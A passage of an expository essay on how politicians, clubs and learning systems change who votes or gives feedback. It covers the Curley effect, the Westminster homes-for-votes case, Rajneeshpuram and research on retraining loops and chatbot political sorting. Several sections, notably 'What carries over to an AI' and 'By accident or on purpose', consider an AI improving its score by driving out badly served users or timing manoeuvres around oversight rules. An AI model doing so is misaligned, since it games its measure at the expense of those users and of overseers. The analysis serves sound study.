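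The tax can leave even the Irish worse off. Their wages depend on working alongside the English, so wages fall when English workers leave, and fewer taxpayers remain to fund the transfers. Glaeser and Shleifer show that this can happen even if no money is wasted.

A policy that hurts everyone can still win an election. For example, an invented city has 100 voters, half Irish and half English. The mayor imposes a tax and loses support in both groups, including among the Irish, who blame him for their lower wages.

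| | Irish voters who support the mayor | English voters who support the mayor | Votes for the mayor | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After the tax, if nobody leaves | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40 | 40% |
| After the tax, if 30 English voters leave | 35 of 50 | 2 of 20 | 37 | 53% |

The mayor has become less popular with both groups and has lost 13 votes, but he now wins. The same thing happened in the 100-user service when the 50 B-supporters left.

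The mayor does better in the published model than in this example, because the model's Irish voters reward him for the transfers and never blame him for the lower wages. That makes the strategy look more attractive than it would with better-informed voters, although the table shows that it can still work when voters give him some of the blame.

Economists who follow Charles Tiebout argue that when people can easily leave, a government has to treat them well or lose its tax base. Mancur Olson similarly argued that rulers who look far enough ahead will avoid ruining the people they rule. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, by contrast, easy exit makes bad policy more attractive, and so does a long horizon, because migration takes years to change an electorate. The results differ because Olson's ruler wants a rich territory to tax, whereas the mayor in the model wants to stay in office. A mayor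 who wants both will try to attract jobs without attracting voters, for instance by bringing in commuters.

The same reasoning can apply when nobody moves house. In a working-paper version, Glaeser and Shleifer (2002) suggest that a workers' party could protect its vote by making it harder for working-class families to rise into a class that votes for the other side. They interpret some of the British Labour Party's past tax and education policies this way. The party then keeps its voters by preventing their circumstances, and so their preferences, from changing.

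### Boston and Detroit

Curley behaved as the model predicts. He gave well-paid city jobs to his supporters and built playgrounds in Irish districts while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart. He also repeatedly insulted the "Anglo-Saxons". By 1950 the old Protestant elite had gone, and Boston's population had grown by 19.5% since 1910, compared with 39.3% for Massachusetts. No other American city that had more than 300,000 people in 1910 grew so slowly over that period.

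It is much less clear that Curley benefited. Glaeser and Shleifer write that he "kept winning elections", but by their own account he won four races for mayor and lost six. Five of the defeats came in 1937 or later, well after a member of the Protestant elite last won the office, in 1925. Boston had become willing to elect an Irish mayor, but voters often chose one other than Curley. One explanation from the model is that once the rival group has left, challengers come from the mayor's own group, so group loyalty no longer helps him.

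Detroit fits better. In 1973 Coleman Young became the city's first black mayor, winning by four percentage points in an election that split almost entirely by race. He won every later election by a wider margin, and beat his last white opponent by 32 points. Black residents rose from 43.7% of the population in 1970 to 75.7% in 1990. Over the same two decades the city lost about a third of its people, the share of households in poverty rose from 18.6% to 29.8%, and unemployment roughly doubled, which mostly hurt Young's own supporters. Young cut the police force by a fifth in 1976, and a 1982 referendum raised the income tax on residents from 2% to 3%.

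These facts are consistent with the model, but they barely test it, because white residents had other reasons to leave Detroit. These included the decline of the car industry, the pull of the suburbs, the memory of a deadly riot in 1967 and, for some, hostility to a black mayor. Young always said he favoured integration, and Glaeser and Shleifer admit that they can't be sure he meant to drive anyone out. Their third case, Zimbabwe, has the clearest evidence of intent, since Robert Mugabe offered to help white citizens leave by "showing them the exit". But we can't infer from a leader's intent how many votes a policy gains, and nobody has measured how many people left because of the leader in any of these cases.

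A proper test would compare mayors who had the same motive but different opportunities. Glaeser and Shleifer begin to do this with New York, where the Irish mayors of Curley's time did not follow his example. New York covered 303 square miles and Boston 48, so it was harder to move out of New York and keep a job there. They also suggest that Harold Washington, Chicago's first black mayor, was too old at 60 to put effort into shaping a future electorate. These comparisons are, as they say, "merely conjectural".

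*Do Political Parties Matter?*, a comparison of American cities, also gives some reason to doubt that an ordinary mayor could reshape a city. It finds only negligible differences between Democratic and Republican mayors in how their cities spend money. Curley and Young were unusual mayors, and both had decades to try. The effect is probably real where one leader stays in office for a long time, groups vote as blocs and the suburbs are close, but the evidence doesn't show that it is common.

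### When members vote on new members

Curley and Young shaped their electorates as mayors. In clubs, trade unions and alliances of states, the members shape the electorate themselves by voting on whom to admit, so they have to consider how the newcomers will vote.

In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev study a society that lasts a known number of periods. A single vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody ever leaves. In each period, a member gains one point for each friend in the society and loses slightly more than one for each enemy. A member can admit a friend immediately, but it can be better to wait until the last period, because a friend admitted earlier may vote in people the member dislikes.

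A member can even benefit from admitting an enemy. In one of their examples, a society starts with a single founder and lasts four periods. The founder has five friends outside the society, and each of them has one friend in a second group. Everyone in the second group likes Dan, who likes only Eve. All other feelings are hostile.

If the founder admits the five friends immediately, they admit the second circle in the next period. They can do this safely because the second circle will keep Dan out until the last period to stop him from admitting Eve. The founder therefore puts up with the second circle for three periods and ends with about 4 points. Waiting one period before admitting the five friends can give the founder about 10 points, because the friends then have less to gain from admitting the second circle early.

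The founder's best move is to admit Eve at the start, along with the five friends. With Eve already in, the second circle would have no reason to delay admitting Dan. The five friends dislike Dan, so they keep the second circle out until the last period, when it can no longer admit him. The founder ends with about 11 points, after losing 4 for Eve's company.

Real members rarely know one another's feelings so exactly, and few would follow the reasoning this far. Still, the example shows that a vote to admit someone is poor evidence that the voter wants them as a member, because the voter may want the newcomer's effect on other people's votes.

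*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) uses majority voting instead. People join in a fixed order, and those who join later prefer a larger club. In each period the members vote on the club's size for the next period, and the members at that size hold the next vote. Roberts proves that the outcome always follows the wishes of the median member, the one in the middle of the order. The club never cycles between sizes, and it eventually settles at one size, which its own median member may dislike.

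Suppose a club can have 3, 5 or 9 members. The median member of the club of 3 wants it to have 5. The median member of the club of 5 wants 9, and a club of 9 would stay at 9. Let a member's loss in each period be the square of the gap between the club's size and the size they want. The median member of the club of 3 loses 4 in every period if the club stays at 3. If it grows to 5, they lose nothing for one period, but the club then votes to grow to 9, and they lose 16 in every period afterwards.

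If each period matters δ times as much as the one before, the total loss is 4/(1 − δ) from staying and 16δ/(1 − δ) from growing. The club therefore stays at 3 if δ is more than 1/4. At δ = 0.9, the loss is 40 from staying and 144 from growing. Only very impatient members would vote to grow, and their club would soon reach 9.

A stricter voting rule would help this club. If any change in size needed a two-thirds vote, the club of 5 could not become 9, because only three of its five members want that. The club of 3 could then safely grow to 5, because two of its three members want to. Making membership harder to change can therefore make a group more willing to admit people.

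Roberts also considers clubs whose members would rather share with fewer people, as in a partnership that divides its profits. The senior members could vote to remove the junior ones, but the smaller club could then vote to shrink again. If exclusion is painful enough, members of middle seniority vote to keep the juniors because they fear being removed next.

### Homes for votes in Westminster

The Conservatives nearly lost control of Westminster City Council, in central London, in May 1986, when their majority fell from 26 seats to 4. Lord Bingham describes their response in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), a judgment of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The council's leader, Shirley Porter, and a small group of colleagues chose the eight wards where the party was most at risk and set a target of 2,200 additional Conservative voters there, an average of 275 per ward.

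The council owned thousands of homes, and for years it had sold a few when they fell empty instead of letting them again. Porter's group believed that homeowners were more likely to vote Conservative, so it decided to sell 250 a year in the eight wards. Notes from a 1986 meeting describe a strategy "to push labour voters out of marginal wards". Officials warned that the sales might leave the council unable to meet its legal duty to house homeless families.

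A barrister told the council that it could not lawfully aim the sales at those wards and had to apply the same criteria across the city. In response, Porter's group raised the citywide target to 500 sales but kept its target of 250 in the eight wards. The housing committee approved the plan in July 1987 by seven votes to five. The plan marked 74% of eligible homes in the eight wards for sale, compared with 28% elsewhere.

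The rules for electoral registration didn't stop the plan either. Porter's plan required the new homes to be available by October 1989, the qualifying date for voting in the 1990 election. The buyers would be real residents who had registered on time, so any sensible residence rule would have let them vote.

A court ruled against this kind of scheme because of its purpose. Councillors are allowed to hope that a good policy will win votes, an ambition Lord Bingham called "the life blood of democracy". But Parliament gave councils the power to sell homes for public purposes, and using it to benefit a party is unlawful. Purpose can be hard to judge because people often act from mixed motives. The Court of Appeal had earlier cleared Porter and her deputy, David Weeks, and one of its judges observed that politicians can't be expected to ignore the votes a decision might lose them.

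In this case, though, the documents left little doubt. Councillors had spent months looking for another reason to choose those eight wards and found none. Lord Bingham called the policy "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Westminster district audit case generally applicable legal principles*). Accountancy Age's *Auditor wins Dame Shirley fight* (2001) put the bill facing Porter and Weeks at £27 million.

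That ruling came 14 years after the committee's vote and 11 years after the election the sales were meant to win. It may deter other councillors, because it made two councillors pay personally. But it didn't house the people who would otherwise have rented the homes that were sold, and it didn't lead to a new election.

### The buses to Rajneeshpuram

In Oregon, a religious commune tried to change an electorate much faster. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a settlement, Rajneeshpuram, in rural Wasco County. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* recounts that they had already gained control of the nearby town of Antelope by moving in and outnumbering its few residents. They next wanted control of the county government.

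In September 1984 the commune began busing in homeless people from cities across the United States, offering free food and lodging, which it described as charity. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* reports that the commune used loudspeakers at dinner to remind the guests that they could register to vote. Some guests later said that it withheld food or bedding from those who refused. By mid-October the commune had spent over $1 million and delivered more than 3,000 registration cards to the county clerk, at a cost of roughly $300 per card.

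Offbeat Oregon, a history column, puts the county's existing roll at about 12,000 voters. Three thousand newcomers would have made up only a fifth of the enlarged roll, so the commune also needed many of its opponents to stay at home. Its leaders planned to keep them from voting by making them ill, and members put salmonella in salad bars in the county's main town, sickening more than 700 people.

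Oregon then let people register as late as election day if they had lived in the state for 20 days. Such an open rule gives both sides a reason to recruit voters, and the commune's opponents planned to use it too. According to AP's *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984), they hoped to register several thousand Oregonians from outside the county at the last minute, although state officials warned them that this was illegal.

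On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, rejected all new registrations and gave each applicant a hearing instead. AP's *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984) reports that she acted on the state's advice and was responding to both groups. Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, planned to hire 50 lawyers to examine the applicants. It was hard to tell whether they intended to stay in the county. Berns's *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (1984) reports that Paulus said the courts had not explained how to decide this, so her office drew up criteria, such as where people lived and worked and whether they had taken part in the community.

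The hearings worked. Officials accepted 14 of about 200 applicants at the first one, nobody from the commune came to the second, and only 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted. The New Republic reports that almost all the homeless guests had gone by the end of the year, so the officials were right to doubt that most of them meant to stay.

But the hearings also burdened people who had nothing to do with the commune. Berns reports that only 19 of the first 174 applicants to receive notice of a hearing lived in Rajneeshpuram. A person who had just moved to the county permanently had to prove it to a lawyer or lose the vote. The officials were also involved in the quarrel. When Paulus announced the plan at a press conference, she barred the commune's combative spokeswoman from attending. In this case the officials' discretion protected the county, but a less scrupulous official could use the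 same discretion to stop any group of newcomers from voting.

Two years later, 66.88% of Oregon voters approved a measure to close the register at least 20 days before each election (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Voter Registration Cutoff Before Election, Measure 13 (1986)*). This rule would not have stopped the commune, which had handed in its 3,000 cards by the 20-day mark. It would have done more to hinder the commune's opponents, who were planning to register late. In a case like this, the rule would mainly give officials time to check applications.

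At every election, the deadline shuts out eligible people who become interested in the last three weeks, when campaigning and news coverage are at their height (Thomas, 2013). Because the deadline is in the state constitution, only another popular vote can remove it (Northwest News Network, *Oregon lawmaker wants voters to be able to register one day before*, 2017). Another attempt to put the question to voters failed in the legislature in 2021 (vLex, *Chapter § 19.3*). Oregon has therefore kept a rule written in response to one unusual commune for decades, while more than 20 other states let people register on election day.

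### What each rule misses

The two cases and the models of clubs suggest what each kind of rule can do.

| Rule | What it blocks | Whom it wrongly excludes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence period | Voters who arrive just before an election | People who have recently moved for good | Lawmakers, who set its length |
| Closing date for the register | Last-minute registration | Eligible people who take an interest late | Lawmakers, or voters if the date is in a constitution |
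| Supermajority for changing who may vote | A narrow majority that wants to add allies or remove rivals | Anyone the original rule unfairly left out | The minority whose consent the majority needs |
| Independent officials | False or temporary registrations | Genuine residents who cannot prove that they will stay | The officials, sometimes under criteria they have written themselves |
| Courts | Use of public power for party advantage | Nobody directly, but victims may wait years for a ruling | Judges, once someone brings them evidence |

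A one-year residence requirement would have stopped the people bused into Wasco County from voting, but it would also have excluded everyone else who had moved there that year. Longer requirements exclude more people, and New Caledonia's frozen roll is an extreme example. Requiring a supermajority to change the electorate protects existing voters against a temporary majority, but it can also exclude people. If only men could vote at first, a third of them could keep women from voting.

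Most of these rules also check people who want to enter the electorate but do nothing for those who leave. A family that moved to the suburbs because Detroit stopped collecting its rubbish lost its vote in Detroit, however long it had lived there. A supermajority requirement would stop a council from striking the family off the roll, but the council could still make the family want to leave. Only a court that examines a policy's purpose could catch that, and judges would need better evidence of intent than anyone has found for Young.

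Glaeser and Shleifer suggest other remedies that make the strategy less rewarding. Term limits force politicians out before they can benefit from migration. A wider electorate also helps, because people who move from a city to its suburbs can still vote in the state. But Glaeser and Shleifer note that many such institutions have drawbacks. Term limits remove good mayors as well as bad ones, and a statewide majority may know little about the city.

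### What carries over to an AI

An AI scored on the share of its current users who are satisfied has the same incentive as Mayor Curley, and often better opportunities to act on it. Its users can leave by closing an app, while Curley's opponents had to sell their houses. It may also be able to infer from each user's past choices what they want, whereas Porter's group had only a general belief about how homeowners vote.

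Long horizons matter for AI too. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, news recommenders changed their audience more when they were selected on their performance over a longer period. Judging a system over short periods would therefore work somewhat like a term limit, but it would also remove rewards for benefits that take time to appear.

A company usually has a financial reason to keep its users that Curley lacked, because it loses their fees when they leave. This incentive protects their place as customers better than their influence. The company could keep selling to people whose feedback it no longer uses, just as a mayor might welcome commuters who work in the city but can't vote there.

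Roberts finds restraint in shrinking clubs because members who fear they will be next have a reason to oppose an expulsion. An AI that decides whom to remove lacks that reason, since it isn't a member and can't be expelled. The users might still protect one another out of the same fear, but only if they can vote on removals and know that one is coming. A capable AI could also find manoeuvres like the admission of Eve, which human members would probably overlook.

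A service that records when each person signed up can easily apply waiting periods and closing dates, although these rules don't show whether two accounts belong to one person. They would stop last-minute recruitment, but a system with access to the dates could prepare for them, as Porter's group did.

The service could protect people who leave by continuing to count them for a time, like a residence period in reverse. If the 50 B-supporters kept their votes for a year after leaving, plan B would keep its majority of 60 to 40 for that year. However, people who no longer use the service would then help decide how it treats those who do. A year's delay would also achieve little if the 50 could never return, since the AI could wait until their votes expired.

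The purpose test is harder to apply to AI. The judges in the Westminster case had minutes and memos recording what people wanted. A developer's documents might contain something similar, but training can favour a behaviour, or a clumsy sign-in page can drive users away, without anyone intending it. A test of effects would work better. Even without the memos, an auditor could have used the gap between 74% and 28% of homes marked for sale to decide where to look. In the 100-user service, 50 of the 60 B-supporters leave and none of the 40 A-supporters do. A gap like that could have an innocent cause, so it would be a poor basis for punishment, but it would be a good reason to delay retraining until someone had found the cause.

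Someone outside the company would need to be able to see the gap. Westminster's auditor came from outside the council and began work after local voters objected. Users of an AI service don't normally know who else has left or what those people wanted. Unless an outsider has access to the records, the company that trains the AI also keeps the list of who is counted, decides who is eligible and hears any complaints.

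## Do learning systems already change who they learn from?

A learning system can lose part of its population without anyone knowing which groups its users belong to, whereas a politician who wants to drive opponents out has to know roughly who they are. The system serves some people badly, they stop using it, and its developers train the next version on the people who stayed. That version serves the group the leavers belong to even worse.

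*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses this loop mathematically. One of its examples is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. People whose speech it keeps getting wrong stop using it, so the next version has fewer recordings of their accents to learn from. Nobody changes how they speak, so the loop works entirely through composition change.

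### How a small imbalance grows

In each round of the model, some users stay, others leave and new ones join. The size of group k changes by the rule

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ(t) is their average loss, which measures how badly the system serves them. The function ν gives the fraction of them who keep using the system at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Developers train each version to minimise the average loss of everyone present, so a group counts in proportion to its size.

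In the simplest case, one group of users wants the system's answer to be −1 and the other wants +1. The system must give everyone the same answer, θ. A user who wants z has a loss of (θ − z)², and a fraction e^(−loss) of users with that loss stay. The answer with the lowest average loss is the average of what the users want. If the groups are equal in size, θ is 0, everyone's loss is 1, and about 37% of each group stay. As long as equal numbers join each group, the groups can remain equal forever.

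A small disturbance upsets this balance. Suppose the +1 group is larger than its balanced size by a small fraction ε, and the −1 group is smaller by the same fraction. The average answer moves to θ = ε. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2ε, so the share of the group that stays rises from 1/e to about (1 + 2ε)/e. Multiplying by the group's size, 1 + ε, and ignoring the ε² term gives (1 + 3ε)/e. Newcomers join both groups equally, so the imbalance in the next round is 3ε/e, which is about 1.10 times the original imbalance.

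Two thirds of that factor comes from retraining, which serves the larger group better. If the answer stayed at 0, the imbalance would shrink to 1/e of its size each round, and newcomers would soon restore the balance. With retraining, a small imbalance doubles about every seven rounds. The table shows one round in which each group gains 1,000 newcomers and ε is 0.05.

| | Group that wants +1 | Group that wants −1 |
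|---|---|---|
| Users this round | 1,661 | 1,503 |
| Loss when the answer is 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Share who stay | 40.6% | 33.2% |
| Users who stay | 674 | 499 |
| Users next round, including newcomers | 1,674 | 1,499 |

The gap grows from 158 users to 175. Over many rounds, the answer approaches what one of the groups wants. If loss is the plain distance between θ and z, the balance is even more fragile, because the best answer jumps to whichever group is larger, however small its lead. No retention function can then keep the groups equal. The 100-user service behaves this way when it picks a plan by majority vote.

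The loop depends on how readily people leave. If users were twice as sensitive, so that only e^(−2 × loss) of them stayed, an imbalance would shrink to about 68% of its size each round, because newcomers, who join both groups equally, would make up most of the users.

That protection disappears if newcomers resemble the people already there. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated platform of 1,000 users on which people leave if they receive no recommendation. A newcomer replaces each person who leaves and is more likely to come from whichever group is larger, as if users recruited people like themselves. One group shrinks from 50.4% of users to 8.9%.

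### Protecting a group nobody has identified

Companies often don't know their users' accents, dialects or politics, so they can't simply give a shrinking group more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't need this information. Ordinary training minimises average loss for the present mix of users, while this method minimises the highest average loss across all mixes within a set distance of the present one.

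The developer has to guess α, the share of the smallest group worth protecting. If the distance, measured by chi-squared divergence, is set to (1/α − 1)², no group of at least that size can have an average loss above the quantity being minimised. In practice, training leaves out everyone whose loss is below a threshold and minimises the average squared excess among the rest. If 90% of users want −1, 10% want +1, and each user's loss is the gap between the output and what they want, ordinary training gives −1, while robust training gives a value close to 0.

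In a simulated classification task with two groups that started out equal, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds. By round 500 almost nobody from that group remained. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested robust training on people. They built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions. Online workers copied out ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help, rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to estimate how many people would stay, then simulated the later rounds. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

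This evidence is encouraging but limited. The workers copied a dialect they may not have spoken. Nobody left between rounds, and saying "no" in a survey is easier than giving up a product.

Robust training also leaves two ways to gain from changing the population. First, it protects people only while some of their group remain in the data. If the 10% who want +1 disappear completely, the system can answer −1 and the worst loss falls to zero. A system judged over many rounds by its worst-served users could therefore improve its score by driving them out. Second, the method gives a small, dissatisfied group far more influence than its size would suggest, so someone who wanted to move the answer would need to recruit fewer people than under ordinary training. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can create high-loss users who look like a neglected minority.

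A developer who does know the groups could impose a fairness rule instead. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that several common rules can still drive a group out. When a system accepts or rejects people from two groups, a rule might require it to use the same cutoff for both, accept the same share of each, or accept the same share of each group's unqualified people. If people leave because the system makes mistakes about them, a group can dwindle under any of these rules. Making the error rate equal across groups prevents this, because it equalises the cause of people leaving.

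Small differences in retention can produce large differences in group size. When the same number of people join a group each round, its size settles at that number divided by the share of users who leave. If two groups gain equal numbers of newcomers, but one keeps 90% of its users each round and the other keeps 80%, the first ends up twice as large.

A company therefore has to know why people leave before it can choose the right rule. If loan applicants leave because the lender rejected them, even correctly, equal error rates may not keep them. Equal error rates also wouldn't help the 50 B-supporters who leave because the sign-in page is clumsy, since the page has nothing to do with the system's accuracy.

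Lenders' data is also incomplete, because they learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining a system only on the people it has accepted can make its predictions wrong, and can undermine the usual guarantee that repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

### When users can switch to a rival

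So far, people who leave a service have had nowhere else to go. With two services, the groups that want −1 and +1 could each have their own, and nobody would suffer any loss. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) find in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* that markets tend to divide this way. In their model, each group moves towards the services that suit it, and each service adapts to its current users. Apart from some fragile exceptions, every stable outcome gives each group a single service. The total loss across all users never rises as users move and services adapt.

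A lower total loss can still leave a small group badly served. Suppose 45% of people want the answer 0, another 45% want 1, and 10% want 5. With two services, the best arrangement is for one to answer 0.5 and the other 5. But the market could settle with one service answering 0 for those who want it and the other answering about 1.7 for everyone else, because nobody would gain by switching. The small group's loss is then about 10.7 instead of zero, and the total loss is nearly six times the lowest possible. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, adding more services lowered the total loss but left some groups worse off.

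Dividing the market also affects what each system can learn. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who sometimes pick the service they are used to and otherwise pick the one that serves them best. It proves that when users choose by habit at least half the time, a service can end up fitting its own audience perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could have served everyone well. The service can't learn to serve people who never use it, and they have no reason to try it. This hardly matters to users who are happy elsewhere, but it matters a lot if an employer or a government later makes everyone use that service.

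Narang and colleagues suggest that a service query its rivals' models and learn from their predictions about people who don't use it. They prove that this limits the damage when the rivals' models are informative enough, for example when one rival is a known market leader or when most of them work well for the whole population. Experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews support the idea. But the service learns only what a rival predicts about the absent users, so it copies the rival's mistakes about them, and those users have no say in either system.

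### Political sorting among chatbots

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a similar process could divide language models by party. In the proposed loop, people's politics affects which model they choose, feedback from a one-sided audience changes the model, and the changed model attracts an even more one-sided audience.

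In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one. Of all participants, 71% went back to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. This may reflect habit or a steady opinion about which model is best.

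To test the effect of feedback, the researchers made two copies of a language model. They had the model write eight answers to each of 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. They then simulated 50 users per question, each of whom preferred the answer most popular with their party to the least popular one. One copy learned from users who were 90% Democratic, and the other from users who were 90% Republican. Both copies then answered 160 new questions.

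The researchers repeated this five times with each of three models. The two copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the new questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, each model would have had a 1 in 32 chance of leaning the expected way in all five runs.

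Some of the disagreement may still come from randomness in training, since the researchers didn't compare pairs of copies trained on the same audience. With gentler training, the copies disagreed less, on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

The effect sometimes spread to new subjects. When the researchers removed a whole subject, such as foreign policy, from the training questions and tested the copies only on that subject, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions on average. For Mistral, a consistent partisan difference carried over mainly to economic and welfare policy. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the partisan difference varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt. A one-sided audience can therefore change a model's answers on subjects the audience never discussed, but the change differs between models.

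### Pooling the feedback

Törnberg and colleagues also tried replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and ran each condition once.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
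| 100% | 3.8% |

Each condition was run only once, but the fall is probably real. A separate experiment on the amount of feedback happened to repeat the 0% condition with different random draws, and its copies differed on 26.9% of questions. Chance can therefore change the result by about five points, far less than the 28-point difference between no pooling and full pooling. The same experiment found that copies differed more when they received more feedback from the same audiences, on 20.6% of questions with 10 simulated users per question and 32.9% with 50.

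The researchers then built a simulation of the whole loop. It has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users' positions never change. In each of 100 steps, every user chooses a model and is more likely to choose one close to their own position. A model at position z, whose audience gives feedback averaging f, then moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

where η sets how strongly it responds to its audience and λ how strongly it returns to the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. With a steady audience averaging 0.3, a model would settle at 0.25. Raising λ to 0.05 would bring it back to 0.15.

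The models begin with small random differences, which grow as each attracts and learns from a different audience. A model's starting position closely predicts its final one (correlation 0.974). Shuffling the feedback so that each model learned from a random set of users removed most of the separation, even though people still chose their models in the same way. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect.

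Whether the differences between the models grow depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The main simulation sets users' sensitivity to politics at about the highest level the companion experiment could plausibly support. The differences grow for some of the values that Törnberg and colleagues consider realistic, but not for others.

The training experiments are designed to exaggerate the problem. The models have between half a billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the feedback comes from simulated partisans who always agree with their party's most popular answer. The 90/10 audiences are far more divided than the companion experiment suggests. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two models with a gap of 19.9 points, each model's audience would be about 60/40.

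No one has shown that users would notice the differences this training produces and choose accordingly. *New data on the political slant of AI models* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reports a related study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models. Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. So a company can probably affect who wants its product by changing the product's political tone, though people who say they are interested may not switch.

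Pooling also has drawbacks. If the 50 B-supporters who leave the 100-user service join a rival that runs plan B, 90 of the original 100 get the plan they want. If the two services pool their feedback and count everyone equally, both run plan B and only 60 get the plan they want. Pooling makes more sense for questions on which a society needs common ground, such as what a law says or who won an election, than for matters of taste. Törnberg and colleagues recognise that somebody must also decide which groups the pool represents and how to combine their answers. Companies may also not want to share their data with competitors.

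A single model could avoid the choice by giving each user a different answer. In an exploratory run, the researchers trained models on balanced feedback that named each user's party. Telling the model that the user was a Democrat rather than a Republican changed 19–24% of Mistral's answers but only 3–4% of Qwen's. This personalisation might keep both parties on the same service. It would also hide the division between them, because users don't see one another's answers.

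### Do badly served users leave real chatbots?

Live feedback from users can alter commercial chatbots. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (Free Systems) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update after its chatbot became too agreeable to users, and said it would rely less on short-term feedback in future. This case does not show that the chatbot then changed who was using it.

The loop also requires people to leave when a chatbot serves them badly. Refusals can be used to measure this, because a model sometimes refuses a request that it answers on another occasion. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses that randomness as a natural experiment. It finds nearly identical risky requests in logs of conversations with 15 language models, and compares what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer.

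The logs allowed 13 reasonably precise estimates, some for the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points.

Simply comparing refused and answered requests would have been misleading. People whose requests the model Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue, but after adjusting for what they had asked, the difference was only 3 points and might have been chance. People who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway, so a company that saw them leave might wrongly blame its refusals.

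The effect also depends on who is asking. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with many more risky requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, most of those who wrote back after a refusal repeated the request or pushed harder. Persistent users may therefore supply more feedback after a refusal than users who give up.

Kireyev measures whether people continue the same conversation, not whether they leave the service. Someone who closes a chat after a refusal may return the next day. The study also assumes that it matched requests so closely that chance determined which ones a model refused. It does show that a safety rule can filter feedback within a single conversation. Developers may welcome some of this filtering, for example if people looking for help with a crime give up and later versions learn less from them.

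### By accident or on purpose

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, the system loses users as a side effect. Each version minimises loss on its current users, and training does not reward it for who uses it in the next round. The same model shows how easily a developer could change this. Suppose the 60 B-supporters are at +1 and the 40 A-supporters are at −1, the service can choose any compromise between the two plans, and nobody new joins.

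| Service's position | B-supporters who stay | A-supporters who stay | Total who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, halfway between the groups | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| 0.2, the average of what users want | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| 1, exactly what B-supporters want | 60 | 1 | 61 |

Ordinary training arrives at 0.2. But a company that tried several versions and kept the one with the most returning users would pick the last, which drives out nearly all the A-supporters. Nobody at the company would need to dislike them, or even know they existed. Mayor Curley gained when his opponents left, whereas this company gains by satisfying one group completely, even though it loses the other.

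The result depends on the assumed retention function, and a real company may have other reasons to keep a broad audience. Still, the result shows that measuring success by the number of users who return may not protect a minority.

The closest evidence that a learning system would select its users to improve its score still comes from a simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Its audience changed faster when the researchers repeatedly copied the most accurate recommenders. Neither the retention research nor the work on partisan feedback tests for this kind of selection in a product that people use. The case that systems can lose groups by accident is much stronger. It rests on proofs, simulations and experiments on separate parts of a loop in which bad service drives people away and retraining then makes the service worse. No study has followed a deployed system through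 the whole loop.

An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, because in both cases they would see in the records that a group left and the next version suited it less. A company could learn more by checking whether it chose between versions based on retention, and whether the version it chose kept some groups and lost others.

### Asking a panel instead of the users

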